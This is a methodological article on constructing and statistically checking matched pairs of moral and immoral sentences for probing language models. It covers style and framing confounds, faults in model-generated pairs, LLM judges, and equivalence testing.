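$$\max\left(0,\ \lVert f(a)-f(p)\rVert^2-\lVert f(a)-f(n)\rVert^2+0.1\right)$$

This is zero only when the anchor is at least 0.1 closer to the sentence that shares its style than to the one that does not. When *n* paraphrases the anchor, *f* can meet this condition only by weighting style more than content.

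The separation of style from content is incomplete. One test checks whether an embedding places a text closer to another text in the same style or to one with the same content. Averaged over five kinds of style, Patel and colleagues' main model placed it closer to the same-style text only 29% of the time, compared with 22% for an earlier style embedding and 5% for an ordinary language model. For formality alone the figure was 72%, so the model is more useful for comparing formality than for comparing style in general.

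The two texts in a moral pair will be some distance apart even if their style is identical, because content still affects the embedding. A researcher therefore needs a baseline, such as the distance between each text and a deliberately formal or colloquial rewrite of it. If the distances within moral pairs are much smaller than this baseline, and the differences do not all point the same way, the pairs are probably well matched in register.

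### Framing

Framing can change the verdict as well as provide a cue. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* compares how small edits and changes of viewpoint affect models' verdicts on forum posts. Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing a trivial detail, changed 7.5% of verdicts. This is little more than chance variation, because rerunning a model changed its verdict 4 to 13% of the time. Rewriting the posts as ordinary first-person or third-person accounts changed 24.3% of verdicts.

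Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten texts and agreed that all kept the central conflict. But the rewrites removed the forum's characteristic language, and the instructions to the models changed with the format. The posts were already in the first person, so at least part of the effect must come from something other than grammatical person.

Other experiments change less. *ABHBench* (2026) puts models in the position of an android that must decide, among other things, whether to shoot. Switching the prompts from the first to the third person, while keeping the scenario and dialogue word for word, significantly changed how often some models chose to shoot. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) keeps the dilemma the same and changes only the instruction. GPT-4o gave the narrator an average moral score of 2.72 as an outside observer, 3.30 when told to imagine being the narrator, and 1.82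 when told to imagine being the narrator's opponent. Llama 4 Maverick's scores were 2.71, 3.83 and 2.28.

A moral pair therefore needs the same narrator, grammatical person and instructions in both versions. Quotation and reported speech need particular care because they add a second point of view. "Her neighbour said that she had sold the bicycle" reports a claim that may be false, so readers may hold back their judgment. The reporting verb can also reveal the verdict, because "admit" and "confess" imply wrongdoing. Using the neutral "said" in both versions solves this problem. If the quotation comes at the end, the last token may be a closing quotation mark, which is fine as long as both texts have one.

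The words around each text have to match too, including those around any control texts. Liga and colleagues' original moral phrases ended in "is morally", while most of their neutral ones ended in phrases such as "is typically", and features that seemed to detect moral content mostly responded to the word "morally". The controls should also be about the same kind of subject as the moral texts. Reblitz-Richardson warns that if the moral sentences are about people and the neutral ones are about, say, electrical circuits, a probe can succeed by detecting whether a sentence mentions a person.

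### One pair in twelve versions

Both texts in a pair share a register and framing, but these can vary from pair to pair. If every pair uses the same style, a researcher can't tell whether the moral direction works in other styles. The table shows the bicycle pair in three registers and two framings, with the moral version first.

| Register | Third person | First person |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | She sold the bicycle she had bought / borrowed from a neighbour. | I sold the bicycle I had bought / borrowed from a neighbour. |
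| Colloquial | She flogged the bike she'd bought / borrowed off a neighbour. | I flogged the bike I'd bought / borrowed off a neighbour. |
| Official | She completed the sale of a bicycle that she had previously bought / borrowed from a neighbouring resident. | I completed the sale of a bicycle that I had previously bought / borrowed from a neighbouring resident. |

The edit is the same in all six pairs. "Flogged" may suggest a slightly dubious sale, but it does so in both sentences of the pair. The official sentences are much longer than the colloquial ones, but that doesn't matter either as long as the researcher compares texts within a row.

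After rewriting many pairs into twelve texts each, the researcher can compute a moral direction from each of the six cells and compare the directions. If they are similar, the moral direction depends little on style. The researcher can also train a probe on plain third-person texts and test it on first-person colloquial ones.

The same texts also show how much a style confound would distort the moral direction. Pairing official descriptions of right acts with colloquial descriptions of wrong ones, and then swapping the registers, gives two directions that each mix register with morality. Averaging them cancels register, as it cancels tone with cheerful and grim pairs, and half their difference is the effect of register alone. *Causal-Steer* (Wang, Yao and Chen, 2026) describes the opposite problem in research on style, where a formality direction picks up some of the content if the paired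 texts differ in content as well as formality.

An experiment with Bible translations shows how strongly a trained classifier can depend on such a confound. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023) describes classifiers trained to recognise a translation's style. One was trained on data in which the verses' content perfectly predicted the right answer. It scored 94.9% on similar data, but 55.3% when content no longer helped, where guessing would score 50%. Another was trained on data in which content did not predict the answer, and it scored 87.4% and 86.7% on the same two tests. The equivalent for moral pairs is to train one probe on right acts described in official language and wrong acts described in colloquial language, train another on all four combinations, and test both on the reverse of the first pairing.

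All twelve versions must stay on the same side of the train-test split, just as the two members of a single pair must. People should also rate each version separately, because rewriting can change the moral verdict as well as the style. For example, a first-person account of selling a borrowed bicycle may sound like a confession in the plain register and a boast in the colloquial one.

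## What goes wrong when a language model writes the pairs?

Rewriting 200 pairs in three registers and two framings takes 2,400 sentences. Even one version is slow to write by hand; Reblitz-Richardson's 200 compositional pairs needed about five rounds of rewriting. A language model can draft that many pairs in minutes.

With a larger set, the direction also depends less on which pairs were chosen. Reblitz-Richardson's later paper, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trains a separate probe for each of six moral foundations, using 32 pairs per foundation and activations of 2,048 numbers. Reblitz-Richardson resampled the 32 pairs 200 times and retrained the probes each time. The new directions had average cosine similarities of 0.74 to 0.85 with the original ones, depending on the layer and foundation. More pairs would reduce this variation, but they would not remove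 a fault that most of the pairs share.

The table lists seven possible faults, with invented examples. In the first six rows, a model has to rewrite "She sold the bicycle she had bought from a neighbour" to describe a wrong act. In the last row, it has to write a morally neutral sentence. "Documented" means researchers have reported the fault in model-written text, and "plausible" means the studies discussed below do not measure it directly.

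| Fault | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The edit is larger than needed | "She broke into a neighbour's shed and sold his bicycle online" | Documented |
| The verdict does not flip | "She sold the bicycle she had won from a neighbour" | Documented |
| One side has moralising or softening words | "She callously sold the bicycle she had borrowed from a trusting neighbour" | Plausible |
| One side is longer | The wrong version always adds "without telling him" | Plausible |
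| Plots and names recur | Dozens of pairs are about Sarah and something she borrowed | Plausible |
| The model refuses to write the wrong version | An apology replaces the sentence | Documented for an early ChatGPT |
| The neutral version keeps moral content | "She lent her bicycle to a neighbour" | Documented |

### Human and model edits in 2023

*People Make Better Edits*, by Sen and colleagues, is an early study, now mainly of historical interest, that measured several of these faults. It compared human revisions of sexist and hateful posts with revisions by Polyjuice (based on GPT-2), Flan-T5 and ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5). The table shows how many tokens each editor changed on average and how similar the revisions were to the originals, measured by sentence embeddings, where 1 means identical.

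| Editor | Tokens changed, sexism | Tokens changed, hate speech | Similarity, sexism | Similarity, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.4 | 6.7 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| ChatGPT | 11.6 | 14.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Flan-T5 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Polyjuice | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

ChatGPT changed much more than people did. It turned "I do not like female engineering teachers" into "I do not have a preference for female or male engineering teachers", although deleting "female" would have been enough. The revision has twelve words instead of seven.

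The other two models made small edits that often failed to change the label. For example, Flan-T5 replaced "more" with "less" in a sentence claiming that men are more willing to take risks than women, and the result is just as sexist. Two of the researchers labelled 100 revisions per model and task without looking at the originals. Across the three models, 57% of the revisions of sexist posts and 70% of the revisions of hate speech kept the original label. ChatGPT did better, but it still failed to change the label in 14% of its revisions of sexist posts and 42% of its revisions of hate speech.

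ChatGPT's hate speech revisions were also easier for a classifier to learn than human revisions, even after Sen and colleagues adjusted for the size and type of the edit. They suggest that these texts were too clear-cut to teach the classifier much. When examples in a moral dataset are easy to learn, the classifier may be relying on loaded wording instead of the act described.

ChatGPT sometimes refused to write a hateful version of a post, then complied when given the same prompt again. Sen and colleagues requested several revisions of each post and got usable hateful versions of 98.6% of the harmless posts and usable harmless versions of 98.6% of the hateful ones, so refusals need not leave large gaps. But if a model refuses mainly the serious wrongs in a moral dataset and the researcher drops those pairs, the remaining wrongs would be milder than intended.

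### Judging whether the label has flipped

Few researchers read every generated text. Most have another model label the revisions and report the flip rate, the percentage whose label has changed. *Truth or Twist?* tested how well such labels agree with human judgment. Five models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families revised news articles, sentences from film reviews, and inference pairs, using two prompting methods. Fifteen models judged the results, and 90 native English speakers labelled 45 revisions for each combination of generator, method and dataset.

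The table shows flip rates for the film reviews under one of the two methods. Phi-4 and Mistral Large come from different developers than the generators.

| Generator | People | The generator itself | Phi-4 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62% | 86% | 86% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 58% | 86% | 85% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 67% | 89% | 90% | 85% |
| Llama 3 8B | 47% | 70% | 70% | 68% |
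| Llama 3 70B | 42% | 86% | 85% | 74% |

Every judge counted more flips than people did. Each human figure is based on only 45 texts and could be off by about 15 points, but the gaps are larger than that. Under the other method, the judges also overcounted for four of the five generators. They mostly undercounted on news topics and inference pairs. *Truth or Twist?* suggests that models have trouble with revisions whose context has only partly shifted to the new label. Moral edits can easily leave the context partly shifted too, as when the seller has "won" the bicycle from her neighbour and readers wonder whether the bet was fair.

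The choice of judge matters, though less than one might hope. *Truth or Twist?* counted how often each kind of judge was closest to the human figure and how often it was furthest away. Judges that came from a different model family than the generator and had not been fine-tuned on the task were closest about 2.2 times as often as they were furthest away. For fine-tuned judges from a different family, the ratio was only 0.54. These judges generally had the highest accuracy on the original datasets, so a high score on a moral benchmark is a poor reason to choose a judge.

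The average errors favour independent judges less clearly. Over all 30 combinations of generator, method and dataset, models judging their own revisions were off by 28 points, Phi-4 by 26 and Mistral Large by 31. On the film reviews alone, the errors were 26, 25 and 20 points respectively. Even the best judges differed from the human figure by an average of 22.78 points. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger than any of these, so their errors may differ in size, but a researcher using a newer judge still has to compare its judgements with people's.

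The argument against using a judge from the generator's own model family is mostly theoretical. Models from one developer usually share training data and methods, so they probably share assumptions about what counts as neutral. Suppose 20 of 100 generated "neutral" sentences have moral content. A judge that recognises 80% of them leaves four among the 84 sentences it accepts. If a related judge recognises only 30% because it shares the generator's assumptions, 14 remain among the 94 it accepts. Adding a second judge that misses mostly the same sentences would remove few of those 14.

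Liga and colleagues had three Claude models, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, check the labels in their expanded sets of pairs. One of the researchers reviewed the flagged items and a sample of 30 pairs. Three models from one family are more likely to make the same mistake than three from different developers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent checks, and the researcher's review of the sample matters more.

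Human annotators can also disagree about edits. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), GPT-4o-mini edited research papers to make their reasoning unsound. Annotators then answered separate questions about whether each edit affected the paper's soundness, was plausible and was minimal. They disagreed on 40% of the edits to conclusions and 33% of those to findings, partly because an inserted word such as "significant" may or may not be a statistical claim. Separate questions would also suit moral pairs, since an edit can flip the verdict and still be implausible or too large.

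### Validity, minimality and fluency

Besides the flip rate, which measures validity, researchers usually report how much an edit changes and how natural the result sounds. Wang and colleagues measured all three for iFlip, in which a language model revises a text and a classifier such as BERT checks whether its prediction has changed to the target label. If it hasn't, the language model gets feedback, such as a written critique or a list of the words that most affected the prediction, and tries again. The process stops at the first success because further revisions can undo it.

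Minimality is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and the revision. Fluency is the perplexity that GPT-2 assigns to the revision. For a text of *n* tokens *t*<sub>1</sub> to *t*<sub>*n*</sub>,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

Here *p* is the probability of each token given the ones before it, so lower values mean more predictable text. The table compares a single attempt by Llama 3.3 70B, using a simple prompt, with iFlip using written feedback.

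| Task and method | Flip rate | Similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, single attempt | 92.4% | 0.868 | 34.9 |
| Film reviews, iFlip | 99.6% | 0.895 | 36.9 |
| News topics, single attempt | 41.6% | 0.707 | 56.6 |
| News topics, iFlip | 90.0% | 0.527 | 63.9 |
| Inference hypotheses, single attempt | 53.4% | 0.929 | 42.4 |
| Inference hypotheses, iFlip | 68.0% | 0.861 | 69.5 |

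On news topics and inference, iFlip flipped more labels but changed more of the text and made it less fluent. On film reviews, it flipped more labels while changing less of the text, so the two goals do not always conflict. Changing an article's topic probably requires replacing much of its content, whereas a few opinion words can decide a review's label.

None of these measures is enough for moral pairs. Wang and colleagues count a revision as valid when it changes the classifier's prediction, but the classifier may be wrong about the new text. If a moral classifier relies partly on tone, repeated feedback from it will push the generator towards harsher wording in the immoral version, introducing a confound that the pairs should exclude.

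High similarity does not rule out loaded words either. "She callously sold the bicycle she had borrowed from a trusting neighbour" is close in meaning to the unloaded version. A measure in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) is more useful here. It gives the share of a model's edits that fall on words people marked as justifying the text's label. The edits in the bicycle sentence are "callously", "borrowed" and "trusting", and only "borrowed" is needed, so the score is one in three. The measure does not reward covering all the marked words, because that would encourage larger edits.

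Perplexity also needs to be compared within each pair, because the average over a whole dataset can look good even when the wrong versions are consistently less fluent than the right ones.

Edits should also be about as large in the control pairs as in the moral pairs. Otherwise, a component of the model could respond differently to the two sets just because one contains larger edits. In Liga and colleagues' original data, edits averaged 7.7 tokens in the pairs they added about non-moral norms, such as etiquette, and 4.2 tokens in the moral pairs. The two texts had the same number of tokens in only 15% of the added pairs, compared with 64% of the moral pairs.

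### A pipeline for 1,200 pairs

The 240 single-word and short-phrase pairs in Reblitz-Richardson's 2026 papers come from a larger set of 1,200. They show how faults can pass through several reasonable filters. Reblitz-Richardson's *DeepSteer* (2026), a software toolkit from the same project, has a simpler pipeline that starts from 300 moral sentences and matches each by word count with a sentence about an everyday subject such as cooking, weather, sports or gardening. A probe could separate these pairs by topic alone. The toolkit can also have a model write the neutral sentences, but if people wrote all the moral ones, a probe could learn to distinguish human writing from model writing instead.

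The newer pipeline works as follows:

1. A person writes seed examples, which then undergo a quality check.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generates pairs from the seeds. Each has a moral sentence and a neutral one on a similar topic, with a similar structure.
3. Automatic gates check that neither sentence is more than 1.5 times as long as the other, that their embeddings are similar and that the neutral sentence contains no explicit moral keywords. They also remove duplicates.
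4. A language model rates the neutral sentences for naturalness and moral neutrality, and the pipeline drops those that fail.
5. The final set has 200 pairs for each of six moral foundations. The experiments use a fixed random sample of 40 per foundation.

The moral sentences describe both good and bad acts, such as offering shelter and betraying a woman. A probe trained to separate them from the neutral sentences therefore learns to detect moral content rather than to distinguish right from wrong conduct.

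The keyword gate removes explicit moral words from the neutral sentences only, so any such word that remains in the dataset marks a moral sentence. This may help explain why a classifier that uses only word counts reaches an accuracy of 0.86 on the 240 pairs. Scanning both sentences in each pair would avoid the problem.

*Output Dilution* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives this example pair for care and harm: "Offering shelter to someone stranded in a storm, everyone helped" and "Offering directions to someone lost in a new city, everyone helped". The second sentence is meant to be neutral, but giving directions to a lost stranger is also kind, and the sentence even ends with "everyone helped". The pair easily meets the length limit, with ten words against eleven, and the two sentences have the same structure. They differ mainly in the danger to the stranger and the effort of helping, so a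 probe could tell them apart by detecting the storm.

The neutral sentence in the fairness example has a different problem. In the moral version, a manager promotes the most qualified candidate despite personal ties, and in the neutral one, the manager promotes whoever applied first. First come, first served is also a rule of fairness, and some readers would consider it a poor way to decide promotions. In the loyalty example, a woman reports either her company's illegal dumping or its quarterly earnings. Reporting earnings is neutral, but it also changes the topic from crime to accounting.

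Such leaks affected the results during development. The probe for liberty and oppression was unstable on an earlier version of the dataset until Reblitz-Richardson removed neutral sentences that accidentally had moral content. In the final version, all six probes reached 100% accuracy within the first 3,000 training steps of OLMo-2 1B. The test for each foundation has only 16 texts, so one text changes the score by about six percentage points, and small differences between foundations mean little.

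Moral content in the neutral sentences also made the six foundations' directions look more alike, according to *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*. This may be because, when both sentences describe moral conduct, the remaining difference between them is how dramatic they are, and drama is common to all six foundations.

A further round of cleaning removed cues such as how formal a sentence was and whether it was about a living being. Reblitz-Richardson reports that this lowered accuracy in the early layers more for OLMoE than for OLMo-2 1B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many small subnetworks. Accuracy in its early layers had apparently depended more on these cues, so the faulty pairs had also distorted the comparison between the two models.

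### A generation procedure that limits these faults

The following procedure leaves fewer choices to the generator. It is meant for pairs that contrast right and wrong versions of the same act, but most of it also applies to moral and neutral pairs.

1. Plan each pair before generating it. Draw the setting, the character's name and the fact that decides the verdict from prepared lists, and limit how often any combination occurs. This prevents dozens of pairs about Sarah and her borrowed belongings.
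2. Have the model write one sentence with a gap and two short phrases to fill it. For example, given Mina, a family home and consent, it might write "Mina read the letter her brother had ___ her to open", with "asked" and "forbidden". A shared sentence keeps the edit small and the lengths close. Rewriting a finished text gives the model more freedom to change things.
3. Ban evaluative words and adverbs such as "callously" from both versions, and run the same keyword scan on both. Have a person mark the words that should decide the verdict, and reject any pair with changes elsewhere.
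4. Repeat the request if the model refuses. If it still refuses, use another model or write the pair by hand. Keep a record of the refusals, so that serious wrongs do not disappear unnoticed.
5. Show each text separately to judges from at least two developers other than the generator's, without fine-tuning them on moral data. Ask them to rate the conduct on a scale from very wrong to very good. A judge that sees both texts can guess which one is supposed to be wrong, even if the wrong version would seem harmless on its own.
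6. Accept a neutral sentence only if its rating is close to the middle of the scale. Offering directions to a lost stranger would probably score too high.
7. Stop revising a pair as soon as it passes, and replace it with a new one if it fails repeatedly. Otherwise, the generator may satisfy the judges by adding harsher words.
8. Have people rate a random sample of both accepted and rejected pairs, with separate questions about the verdict, the plausibility of the text and the size of the edit. The accepted pairs show which faults the judges miss, and the rejected ones show whether the filters are removing good pairs, such as wrongs that sound pleasant.

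## How can one check that a set of pairs is matched?

Careful writing doesn't guarantee matched pairs, so the finished set still needs checking. The table lists five checks in the order they are used. Human ratings come first because they show whether the verdict flips and provide a standard for judging the automatic scores.

| Check | Result that supports matching | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
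| Blind human ratings | Morality differs within pairs, while sentiment, arousal and naturalness barely differ | Properties nobody asked about |
| Automatic sentiment and style scores | Gaps are small and do not favour one side | Tone that depends on context |
| Classifier that receives only these scores | Accuracy near 50% | Properties without a score |
| Classifier that receives only word counts | Accuracy near 50% | Cues in words that occur in only one pair |
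| Test set in which sentiment runs against the verdict | The probe still identifies the wrong act | Confounds other than sentiment |

### Ratings from people who don't know the purpose

Human raters, like model judges, should see only one text from each pair, mixed with unrelated sentences. Otherwise, the obvious difference in verdict may lead them to report a difference in tone. Liga and colleagues' five annotators did not know which category each pair belonged to, but they saw both versions together. This works for judging which version is better, but not for judging whether the two sound equally pleasant.

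Separate groups should rate morality and sentiment, since giving a sentence a low moral rating can lead someone to rate its sentiment lower too. The sentiment raters should answer at least two questions, one about the wording and one about the event. To check naturalness, raters can judge how likely someone would be to write the sentence. Asking raters afterwards what they thought the study was about shows whether they guessed its purpose.

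A handful of raters is too few to judge a single pair. Suppose people's ratings of the same text have a standard deviation of 1.5 points on a nine-point scale. With five raters per text, the measured gap within a pair has a standard error of 0.95 points, so a pair with no real gap will often appear to differ by a point or more. With 20 raters per text, the standard error is 0.47. Averages over many pairs are much more precise, so a small panel can still tell whether one side of the set is rated higher on average.

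### Automatic scores and two classifiers

Automatic scores are easy enough to compute for every text. A lexicon score averages ratings of individual words, so it measures the sentiment of the wording but not of the events described. A sentiment classifier processes the whole sentence and may give the "borrowed" version a lower score because selling a borrowed bicycle is wrong. A gap between the classifier's scores for a pair can therefore come from the moral difference or from mismatched wording, and human ratings of the wording help to distinguish these causes.

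The next check combines the scores. A classifier receives each text's sentiment, arousal, length, formality and perplexity, but not the text itself, and predicts whether the text is the moral or the immoral version. *The Classification Permutation Test* (2016) describes this method for comparing people who received a treatment with people who did not. The researcher shuffles the labels many times, retrains the classifier each time, and checks whether its accuracy on the real labels is unusually high compared with its accuracy on the shuffled labels. For pairs, the researcher shuffles by tossing a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap its two labels.

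This method can detect combinations of features that comparing each feature separately would miss. Suppose the right versions are either short and cheerful or long and grim, while the wrong versions are either short and grim or long and cheerful. Average length and average sentiment can then be the same on both sides, even though length and sentiment together determine every label. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, can use this pattern but a linear classifier can't, so it is worth training one of each.

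*The Same Analysis Approach* (2017), written for brain imaging, recommends analysing possible confounds exactly as one analyses the experimental data. For moral pairs, a classifier trained on the nuisance scores should use the same training method and data split as the probe. One of the paper's worked examples shows that a linear classifier can exploit a difference in variance. In an invented case, every right version has a sentiment score of 0, and the wrong versions score −2 or +2 equally often. The averages are equal, but a classifier that labels everything below −1 as wrong correctly labels all the right versions and half of the wrong ones, for an accuracy of 75%. Researchers should therefore compare the spread of each score as well as its average.

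The word-count classifier gives the lexical floor, provided that both members of a pair stay on the same side of each train-test split. If a pair is split, its shared words push the classifier towards the wrong answer. *The Same Analysis Approach* reports accuracies consistently below chance from this kind of mismatch between a balanced design and the way the data are split. The problem is harder to notice when the changed words predict the verdict, because they push the classifier back towards the right answer and accuracy can be near 50%.

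*The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) follows this rule with a dataset that includes first-person sentences about 14 facets of depression, such as sleep and energy, with seven matched pairs per facet. It keeps the members of each pair together during sampling and splitting, and tests on a whole group of texts left out of training, as Reblitz-Richardson did with one construction at a time.

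Even if the pairs are matched, a classifier's score can differ from 50% by chance. With 100 pairs, a classifier that guessed each of the 200 labels independently would score between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time. A score of 54% is therefore compatible with either no imbalance or a modest one.

### Sentiment against the verdict

The fifth check takes the probe or direction computed from the pairs and tests it on other pairs, in which the right act sounds grim and the wrong act sounds pleasant. An invented example is "The firefighter dragged the screaming widow out of the burning house" and "The firefighter chatted warmly with the widow and pocketed her late husband's watch". Such pairs are not minimal and would be poor training data, but a probe that detects only sentiment will get every one wrong.

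Many directions will mix sentiment with the verdict, and the size of the reversed sentiment gap then determines the result. Take the confounded direction from the two-dimensional example, which is proportional to (2, 3), with moral valence first and sentiment second. A grim right act at (1, −*s*) has a score proportional to

$$2 \times 1 + 3 \times (-s) = 2 - 3s$$

and a cheerful wrong act at (−1, *s*) has the opposite score. The direction classifies both correctly if *s* is below 2/3, and both incorrectly if it is above. An accuracy of 0% at *s* = 1 would not mean that the direction contains no moral information, only that sentiment outweighs it there. Testing several sizes of reversed gap shows where accuracy collapses. The smaller the gap at that point, the more the direction depends on sentiment.

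### Why "no significant difference" doesn't show matching

Researchers often describe two sets of texts as matched on a property when a test for a difference gives *p* > 0.05. The *p*-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the true gap were zero. A high value can mean that the gap is tiny, or that the set is too small for the test to detect a large one.

*A common misapplication of statistical inference* (Sassenhagen and Alday, 2016) examined how often this happens in the journal *Brain & Language*. Eighty-six articles published there between 2011 and the third issue of 2013 reported known properties of their materials or participants, such as word length or age. Of these, 58 ran significance tests on the properties, and 47 of the 58 treated a non-significant result as evidence of a match.

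An equivalence test requires a researcher who claims a match to provide evidence for it. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the usual version, two one-sided tests. The researcher first sets a margin, the largest gap between the sets that would be too small to matter. One test checks whether the data rule out a gap above the margin, and the other checks whether they rule out an equally large gap in the opposite direction. The sets count as equivalent only if the data rule out both.

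With a 5% error rate for each test, this is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because it leaves out 5% at each end, one for each test. For *n* pairs whose gaps have mean *ḡ* and standard deviation *s*, the interval is

$$\bar g \pm t_{0.95,\,n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

where *t* is the 95th percentile of the *t* distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom.

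Suppose people rate the sentiment of 20 pairs on a nine-point scale, and the right versions are rated more pleasant by an average of 0.4 points, with a standard deviation of 1.0. The standard error is 1.0/√20 = 0.224, so the gap is 1.79 standard errors from zero and *p* = 0.09. This is not significant at the usual 0.05 level, but an ordinary test on 20 pairs would miss a true gap of 0.4 about 60% of the time. For the 90% interval, the relevant value of *t* is 1.73, so the interval runs from 0.01 to 0.79. It extends past a margin of 0.5, so the pairs fail an equivalence test with that margin.

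With 100 pairs, an average gap of 0.15 and the same standard deviation, the standard error is 0.1 and the interval runs from −0.02 to 0.32, so these pairs pass. The table adds two other cases because Lakens distinguishes four possible outcomes.

| Pairs | Mean gap | *p* for a difference | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Inside a margin of ±0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.79 | No | No |
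| 100 | 0.15 | 0.14 | −0.02 to 0.32 | No | Yes |
| 400 | 0.15 | 0.003 | 0.07 to 0.23 | Yes | Yes |
| 100 | 0.60 | below 0.001 | 0.43 to 0.77 | Yes | No |

The set of 400 pairs has a gap no larger than the second set's. It fails the ordinary test only because it has more pairs, which makes the estimate of its gap more precise.

Raising the significance threshold of the ordinary test does not solve the problem. *Randomization Tests to Assess Covariate Balance When Designing and Analyzing Matched Datasets* (2018) notes that some researchers raise it to 0.15 or 0.2 to avoid missing an imbalance, while others recommend equivalence tests. A threshold of 0.15 would flag the first two sets in the table, even though one of them is well inside the margin.

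### Choosing the margin

No statistical rule makes half a point negligible. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, suggest basing the margin on the rival explanation. In their example, a drug halves a muscle's force, and a rise in acidity might be responsible. If it takes a change of about 0.3 pH units to halve the force, a cautious margin is 0.1. A change within that margin can't by itself explain the loss of force.

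The same reasoning works for sentiment. The researcher can measure how far a one-point difference in sentiment moves morally neutral texts, such as accounts of good and bad luck, along the moral direction. If a gap of 1.5 points would produce the separation observed between right and wrong acts, a sentiment difference within a margin of 0.5 points can explain at most about a third of that separation.

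Lakens suggests that researchers without a theoretical or practical basis for a margin use the smallest effect they have enough data to detect. This is a poor rule for matching, because smaller datasets get wider margins. With a standard deviation of 1.0 and the usual target of an 80% chance of passing when the true gap is zero, the margin would be about 0.7 for 20 pairs but only about 0.3 for 100.

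The researcher should also set the margin before computing any gaps. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, warns that a margin chosen after seeing the data can be tuned to the result. A smaller margin requires more pairs. Lakens's formula, adapted to pairs, gives 35 pairs for a margin of 0.5 standard deviations, 96 for 0.3 and 215 for 0.2, for an 80% chance of passing when the true gap is zero. If the true gap is 0.2 standard deviations, a margin of 0.5 needs about 70 pairs instead of 35.

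### What an equivalence test leaves open

Passing the test shows that a set is balanced on average, but individual pairs may still be badly matched. If the gaps in the set of 100 pairs follow a bell curve, about a third of the pairs have a measured gap of more than one point in either direction. Some of that spread comes from noisy ratings, but a researcher who needs every pair to match, as in activation patching, should report the distribution of the gaps and inspect the largest.

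Sassenhagen and Alday make a more basic objection to testing the materials at all. A significance test uses a random sample to draw conclusions about a larger population, but the researcher wants to know about these particular texts, which are not a random sample. The objection applies to equivalence tests too. If the 20 pairs are the whole dataset and the ratings are exact, the average gap is 0.4 and needs no interval. Intervals are useful when the ratings are noisy or the pairs represent others that the same procedure could produce. Both are common with generated pairs, but the averages and standard deviations belong in the report either way.

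Sassenhagen and Alday recommend matching as well as possible, describing the remaining gaps, and including the confound in the final analysis. For pairs, one could regress the gap in probe scores on the gap in sentiment. The intercept estimates the gap in probe scores for a pair with equal sentiment.

This correction works only if the sentiment scores are reliable. Suppose a probe responds only to sentiment, so the gap in its scores for each pair equals the true sentiment gap, and the average gap is 0.4. If half the variance in the measured sentiment gaps is noise, the regression slope will be about 0.5 instead of 1. Sentiment then accounts for only 0.2 of the average gap, and the other 0.2 becomes an intercept that looks like a moral effect. Matching is still worthwhile because a smaller average gap leaves less for the regression to correct.

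### Selecting pairs on a noisy score

If one generates many pairs, scores them all and keeps those with the smallest sentiment gaps, the selected pairs will look better matched than they are. This procedure keeps pairs whose true gap is small, but also pairs where an error in the score happens to hide a larger gap.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 pairs in which the right version is more pleasant by 0.8 points on average. The true gaps have a standard deviation of 1.0, and the scorer adds errors with the same standard deviation. Keeping only pairs with a measured gap between −0.25 and +0.25 leaves about 120. For a pair with a measured gap *m*, the best estimate of the true gap is

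$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times m$$

because true differences and errors contribute equally to the spread. The selected pairs have an average *m* close to zero, so their average true gap is about 0.4. On the original scores, their 90% interval runs from −0.01 to 0.03, and they pass the equivalence test with ease. A second scorer with independent errors of the same size would give an interval of about 0.2 to 0.6, and the set would fail.

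If the errors come from human raters, new raters are enough to reveal the problem. An automatic scorer usually gives a text the same score every time, so the second instrument must be of a different kind, such as human ratings after selection by a classifier. Two classifiers trained on the same film reviews may well make the same mistakes. The researcher should also use the second instrument only once, to evaluate the whole set. Dropping the pairs that score badly on it would turn it into another selection tool, and checking the set would then require a third instrument.

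The same problem arises when researchers use the pairs to select components of a model. Liga and colleagues found that components looked more specific to morality when tested on the pairs used to select them, and that selecting them on separate pairs removed this inflation.

### The moral pop-out dispute

A set can also pass every planned check and still differ in something nobody thought to measure. Gantman and Van Bavel (2014), in *The moral pop-out effect*, showed people words and non-words so briefly that they could barely see them, and asked whether each was a word. People recognised moral words more often than non-moral words of the same length and frequency. The researchers concluded that moral concerns may shape what reaches awareness.

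In a later experiment, Gantman and Van Bavel (*Exposure to Justice Diminishes Moral Perception*, 2016) showed 79 students each word for 40 milliseconds, followed by a row of ampersands. The students identified 63% of the moral words and 58% of the others. Another group of students had rated the words for moral relevance on a five-point scale, giving the moral words 3.84 and the others 2.03. The moral words were also more arousing and more extreme in valence, but the advantage for moral words had persisted in earlier analyses that included these properties.

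Firestone and Scholl (2015), in *Enhanced visual awareness for morality and pajamas?*, noticed a different problem. The moral words, which included "crime", "law", "guilty" and "jail", were related to one another, while the control words, such as "steel", "tired" and "house", had little in common. Reading a word makes related words easier to recognise afterwards. This effect, called semantic priming, depends on memory and has nothing to do with morality.

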